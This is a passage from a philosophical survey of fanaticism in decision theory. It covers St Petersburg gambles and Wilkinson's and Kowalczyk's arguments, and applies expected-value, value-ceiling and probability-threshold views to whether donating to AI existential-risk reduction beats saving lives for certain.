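A god might offer believers an afterlife whose length depends on coin flips. It would last 2 years if the first flip lands heads, 4 if the first heads comes on the second flip, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Nobody who accepts this offer would live forever, and the chance of living more than 1,024 years is only 1 in 1,024. But the expected length is infinite, because each possible length adds one year to the sum: (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … Someone who maximises expected years would therefore give up any finite number of certain years for any chance, however small, that this god exists. Other fanatics who accept eventwise dominance face similar wagers, though the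 payoffs may need to grow faster.

This version of the wager arises even if infinite value is impossible. Fanatics cannot use the continuity axiom to dismiss it as ill-formed, because they already violate that axiom by preferring any chance of such a gamble to a guaranteed good. To avoid the problem, they would have to rule out lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, but uncertainty about the size of the future seems able to take that form.

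### Wilkinson's reply

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes to Russell that full separability is false. He replaces it with the weaker principle that the background makes no difference as long as it is probabilistically independent of both options, meaning that learning how the options turned out would tell you nothing about the background. In Russell's example, the same coins determine what happens here and in the distant galaxy, so the weaker principle does not apply and the contradiction does not arise.

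The principle does apply to ancient Egypt, since whether a charity succeeds today is independent of how well people lived there. We can therefore use the Cauchy distribution again. By stochastic dominance, the gamble plus the uncertain past is better than the certain good plus the uncertain past. The principle then lets us remove the past from both options, so the gamble is better on its own.

Wilkinson still has to explain why we should accept this principle but not full separability. He first considers a version of the Sure Thing Principle, on which an option is better overall if it is better given every possible answer to some question. He rejects it because, when the question has infinitely many answers, it conflicts with fanaticism in the same way as Negative Reflection. His replacement applies only if each answer leaves you with the same pair of lotteries, with a constant added to every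 outcome. Learning about Egypt meets this condition, but learning the result of a St Petersburg gamble does not, because you are then comparing an unplayed gamble with a fixed payoff that depends on the result.

This resolves the contradictions Russell found among Wilkinson's premises, though there may be others. Wilkinson says only that, as far as he can tell, the new principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and fanaticism. There is also a reason for the restriction, which is that differences in value between outcomes matter more than their absolute levels.

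But the new principle is very strong. Whenever one lottery has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes the first stochastically dominant, so the principle implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Wilkinson's original strategy was to defend fanaticism from premises that people who reject expected value theory could accept, but someone who thinks it is reasonable to be cautious with moral value now has a good reason to reject the new principle. His reply also doesn't make St Petersburg gambles any less strange, because he accepts that the general principles they violate are false.

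### Kowalczyk's islands

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk gives an argument that does not use separability or an uncertain past. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat but cannot go to both. The small island has one person on it, and you are certain to reach it. The large island has four people on it, and you have a one-in-three chance of reaching it.

Suppose first that you don't know who is where, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go to the small island, each person has a 1/5 (3/15) chance of survival. If you go to the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and, if there, a 1/3 chance of being rescued, so their chance of survival is 4/15. Going to the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it is plausibly the better choice.

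Going to the large island is still better after you learn who is on which island, because the same number of people will survive in each case as before, and it should not matter which people they are. The reasoning works for any numbers. With one person on the small island and a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the large one, the large island is better if it has more than a billion people.

This argument should appeal to some people who would reject Wilkinson's. No individual has to trade a likely benefit for an unlikely larger one, because everyone gets a better chance of the same benefit. The argument is therefore compatible with some forms of risk aversion, and with thinking that individuals may ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives. It also avoids Russell's objections to separability and reflection. But it establishes fanaticism only about rescuing people, so it does not settle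 whether we should gamble on creating new lives, as in Dyson's Wager.

Kowalczyk's premises also contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist. In one example, two ways of helping an infinite row of people have the same chance of saving any given number of them, but the first gives each person a better chance of survival. One premise implies that the first way is better, and the others imply that the two ways are equally good.

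Kowalczyk suggests that our concept of betterness may be indeterminate here, much as there may be no single right way to compare the sizes of infinite collections. There are as many square numbers as whole numbers if we pair each number with its square, but fewer if a whole must be larger than any of its parts. We could restrict either of the conflicting premises, and fanaticism would be true both ways. This answers Russell's worry that restricted principles are arbitrary, but only if both ways of extending the concept of betterness are equally good.

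Kowalczyk is also more sympathetic than Wilkinson to people who feel uneasy about particular gambles. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You could accept fanaticism and still reasonably doubt that the donation is better than saving one life for certain. An infinite prize removes this reason for doubt, since any probability above zero is enough to favour the gamble.

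## What accepting or rejecting fanaticism means for AI risk

In this debate, AI risk is the danger that advanced AI will kill everyone or do comparable and permanent damage to humanity's prospects. People who want to prioritise it often point to how much is at stake, and critics sometimes reply that this is Pascal's wager without God. The criticism fits some arguments for working on AI risk much better than others, because the arguments rely on probabilities of very different sizes.

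### How small the probabilities are

The most Pascalian arguments come from Bostrom. According to Russell, Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could contain 10²³ human beings. If each life lasts a century and the population lasts a billion years, that makes 10³⁰ lives. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by 10⁻²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 people directly.

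Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a later version with even larger numbers. Suppose an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² digital lives, and that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Bostrom put the figure at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which understates what his own numbers imply. Someone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to distrust this argument, since it would justify almost any sacrifice for almost any reduction in risk.

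Estimates of the danger from AI are usually far higher than the tiny probabilities at issue in the debate over fanaticism. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and the respondents disagreed widely. But a 5% chance of catastrophe, like a 5% chance of a house fire, is too large to be Pascalian.

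A donor, however, can't choose whether there is a catastrophe, only whether to make one slightly less likely. The figures in this example are purely illustrative:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe without a new $10 billion safety programme | 10% |
| AI catastrophe with the programme | 9% |
| The whole programme averts a catastrophe | 1 in 100 |
| One $10,000 donation to the programme averts a catastrophe | 1 in 100 million |

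The last row assumes that every dollar helps equally. A government deciding whether to fund the whole programme can think that a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction is worth $10 billion without accepting fanaticism. The donor's chance is a million times smaller. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the donation saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with five if it buys bednets at Wilkinson's price of $2,000 a life. So the donor's case depends on a willingness to act on a very small chance, but not on astronomical numbers of future people.

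The assumption that the programme cuts the risk by a percentage point is probably the hardest to defend. If the programme achieved a hundredth of that, the donation would save 0.8 lives in expectation, and the bednets would do better unless we counted future generations.

Tarsney thinks "very small probabilities" is the wrong description of the donor's choice. If you stay at home on election day, your candidate still has a middling chance of winning, and your vote would slightly increase it. Similarly, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of not surviving, and a donation slightly raises the chance of survival. He argues that we should care about how things turn out, not about whether we made the difference.

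This redescription doesn't solve the donor's problem, though. Tarsney expects that anyone who dislikes giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one will also dislike giving it up for a tiny increase in a middling chance of that huge good. The 10% figure shows that the danger is real, but not that a small contribution to reducing it is worth more than a sure good.

The size of the future adds a further uncertainty. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) examines whether our influence on the far future fades so quickly that we should focus on the present. His models favour the far future if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible empirical assumptions this result depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Preventing extinction might be likely to save billions of people, yet most of its expected value could still come from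 a few very unlikely futures. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend giving priority to the far future in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), but they list the worry that expected value reasoning is too fanatical here among the weakest points in their case.

### If fanaticism is true

A fanatic has no objection in principle to the donor's odds or Bostrom's. But fanaticism also leads to infinity obsession, so the finite stakes that made AI risk seem important may hardly count.

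Accepting fanaticism might make little difference in practice, since helping humanity survive and flourish could serve both finite and infinite aims. Beckstead and Thomas connect this idea with what Bostrom calls an empirical stabilising assumption, that whatever is best if only finite payoffs are possible is also roughly best overall. It is hard to see how we could pursue infinite value now except by making our descendants more capable in general. If AI killed everyone, humanity could no longer pursue either aim, so someone who came to accept fanaticism could support much the same AI safety work as before.

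Beckstead and Thomas's point about smoking also applies to AI risk. Accepting fanaticism would change the reasons for working to reduce that risk, because the deaths of 8 billion people would matter little compared with the lost chance of an infinite payoff.

The two aims could also conflict. If an AI system guaranteed everyone a wonderful life for a billion years but permanently prevented infinite research, an infinity-obsessed person might consider that outcome nearly as bad as extinction. The stabilising assumption is most plausible for the choice between survival and extinction, and less plausible for choices between ways of surviving.

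AI safety may also not be the best way to pursue infinite value. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) points out that it would be suspiciously convenient if the effects of our other actions on the probability of infinite value always cancelled out exactly. A fanatic would therefore have to keep looking for tiny differences in that probability and acting on them.

In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, Eric Sampson addresses secular longtermists, who think improving the far future should be a leading priority but don't usually worry about damnation. Christians and Muslims have long warned that billions of people may be going to hell forever. Sampson argues that, by longtermists' own standards, this risk is at least as important as many of those they work on, so they must either work on it too or stop working on other risks whose reduction has a similar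 or lower expected value.

A longtermist who accepts fanaticism and infinite stakes can't dismiss hell as too improbable. They would have to argue that the claims of rival religions cancel out, or that we have no idea which actions reduce the risk of hell. Someone who rejects fanaticism can ignore hell if they think its probability is too low to matter, but they have to apply the same standard to AI. A donor who acts on a 1 in 100 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe can't dismiss a 1 in a million chance of hell just because it is small.

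### If value has a ceiling

One way to reject fanaticism is to say that there is a limit to how good things can be. Bostrom's argument then fails, because 10⁵² lives might be barely better than 10¹². A related view puts the limit on utility, the number whose expectation we should maximise, rather than on value. Each extra life is then as valuable as the last but counts for less when we make risky choices.

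A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make AI risk less important. Tarsney supposes that extinction is fairly unlikely and that the future will probably be very good if we avoid it. Say it would reach 99.99% of the ceiling. All other improvements to that future are then worth at most 0.01% of the ceiling in total, and saving five lives is a minute part of that. Extinction might reduce value by half the ceiling. So even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be better than saving lives for certain, which is the sort of conclusion a ceiling is supposed to prevent.

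But if other galaxies already contain enormous numbers of happy people, the universe's value may be close to the ceiling whatever happens to us. Human extinction would then make little difference. It seems wrong that the importance of AI safety depends on how well aliens are doing. This is a version of the Egyptology objection.

Barrett gives a case that is even harder to accept. You are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy lives, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are the only person in it. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single life if you are alone. If 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second option is better, which means preferring a tiny chance of a tiny gain to a near-certainty of an enormous one.

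A theory that sets an upper limit on value also needs a lower limit, which would imply that, past some point, further suffering barely matters. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. This matters for AI risk because some people worry that AI could lead to vast suffering as well as to extinction.

### If tiny chances don't count

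Another way to reject fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. For the worked example, it matters a great deal where we put it. Barrett lists several proposals, to which the example's figures can be compared:

| Proposed threshold | Whole programme (1 in 100) | One donation (1 in 100 million) | A 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | counts | ignored | ignored |
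| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | counts | ignored | ignored |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | counts | counts | ignored |

Any exact threshold for ignoring small probabilities seems arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas use 0.00001 as an example. If value is unbounded, any sure good, however large, is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some greater finite good, which is hardly less objectionable than accepting the same gamble at 0.00001. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, like the number of hairs someone must lose to be bald. We can then say that a 1 in 100 chance clearly counts and a 10⁻²⁰ chance clearly doesn't, without saying exactly where the change happens. This is plausible, but an individual donor's chance of making a difference may fall in the vague region.

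The effect of a threshold also depends on what it applies to. Under tail discounting, we ignore an option's very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability. Survival has a 90% chance and catastrophe has a 10% chance, so neither is in the ignored tails, and the donor's reduction of the risk from 10% to 9.999999% counts just as much as it does under expected value theory. Petra Kosonen argues more generally, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism.

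Barrett is more attracted to a version that does affect what the donor should do. It compares each option with what would have happened anyway, and ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. In his example, research has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, but there is already an independent 1% chance that those lives will exist. Tail discounting no longer ignores the research, because 10²⁷ lives is now a reasonably likely outcome. Barrett's version still ignores it and favours saving 1,000 lives instead. If the threshold is Buffon's or Condorcet's, his version also implies that the AI donor should buy bednets, while a government deciding on the whole programme should fund it.

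Ignoring small probabilities creates a problem for groups. If a million people each ignore their own 1 in 100 million chance, the programme gets no money, even though they would all agree that the programme as a whole was worth funding. They could avoid this by deciding together, but then the right choice depends on whether we treat them as one agent or a million.

Barrett accepts two other drawbacks. His version sometimes violates stochastic dominance, and it can lead someone to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Each trade adds a risk too small to count, but the combined risk eventually becomes large enough to count, and the person then pays to go back. Barrett replies that fanatics can lose even more. They would pay a little to swap one St Petersburg gamble for a slightly better one, then pay any finite amount to swap back once they learned the better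 gamble's result.

Another approach is to doubt the probabilities themselves. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is often too imprecise to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that we sometimes have good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. This seems a strong response to Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰. It is weaker against the case of the AI donor, whose small probability comes from dividing a much larger estimate by the number of donations. If the 1% estimate for the whole programme is reasonable, the donors' shares of it can't all be zero.

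### If neither attitude is required

Tail discounting does not make it permissible for the AI donor to prefer bednets, and a ceiling on value may not either. To guarantee that it is permissible, we need a stronger principle on which some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the starting probability. Tarsney shows that this principle leads to a cycle.

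Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, each starting with 1,001 units of value. Suppose also that you prefer a sure gain of one unit to avoiding a catastrophe in one more state, because you think a probability of 1 in 1,000 is too small to matter.

- After the first trade, you have 1 unit in one state and 1,002 in each of the others.
- After the second, you have 2 units in two states and 1,003 in each of the others.
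- After the thousandth, every state has had its catastrophe, and you have 1,000 units for certain.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but together they leave you with less than you started with. A society could accept a thousand benefits from AI in the same way, each adding 1 in 1,000 to the probability of catastrophe, until catastrophe was certain.

The argument requires only that any outcome could be slightly better, that a guaranteed better outcome beats a guaranteed worse one, and that preferences shouldn't form a cycle. The units are illustrative, so the argument needs neither expected value theory nor unlimited value. Tarsney doesn't completely rule out accepting the cycle, since it would take at least 10¹⁵ steps with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, but he thinks accepting it is a serious drawback.

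He recommends a middle view to people who dislike fanaticism. On this view, rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite, and a person may have no settled preference between a sure good and a small shift in the probability of a vast one. The AI donor could then reasonably choose either charity. To avoid the cycle, they would have to treat each choice as a commitment and refuse any later trade that would leave them worse off than at the start.

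This gives very little help to a donor who wants to know which charity is better. Tarsney also says that the only reason he has given to prefer the middle view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and he leaves Wilkinson's arguments for another occasion.

### Long shots for people who reject fanaticism

Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough if you are unsure that you are right. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their confidence between several theories of value, each of which ranks options by the expectation of some utility function. Suppose this person also maximises expected utility, and always follows the theories when they agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

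u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every theory has a weight above zero, so if even one is fanatical, and its utility function therefore has no upper limit, the weighted sum has no upper limit either. Someone who is 99% confident that value has a ceiling would still have to accept fanatical gambles, including Bostrom's if the numbers were large enough. You could avoid this by following the theory you find most plausible, but then a serious chance that you are wrong about AI risk would make no difference to what you do.

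Uncertainty about the rest of the universe could also require us to take some long shots. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2020) proposes only one rule, which is to reject stochastically dominated options. If we are uncertain enough about how much value exists elsewhere, many options with higher expected value become stochastically dominant, as in Wilkinson's example of the uncertain past. The rule could therefore guide the donor, even though it seems too weak to do so.

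To apply that example to the AI donor, suppose the background value follows the same thick-tailed distribution, with a 50% chance of lying within a billion lives of the centre, and treat the donation as an independent 1 in 100 million chance of saving 8 billion lives. Saving five lives for certain raises the probability that total value reaches the centre by about 1.6 in a billion. The AI donation raises it by about 4.6 in a billion, and it also gives a larger increase for every other total. The donor would therefore be required to choose AI safety, even if we assume neither fanaticism nor expected value theory.

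The same reasoning doesn't require the donor to take Bostrom's gamble. However large the prize, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success can't raise the probability of reaching any total by more than 10⁻²⁰, and saving five lives raises it by far more for totals near the centre of the distribution. Tarsney (2025) lists as forthcoming a later paper on background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, whose title describes this result well.

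How far that point extends depends on our background uncertainty. If we were uncertain about 10³⁰ lives elsewhere instead of a billion, we could be required to act on even a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Tarsney defends the view that such uncertainty can affect what we ought to do, but this view implies that learning more about distant galaxies could change whether a donor is permitted to buy bednets.
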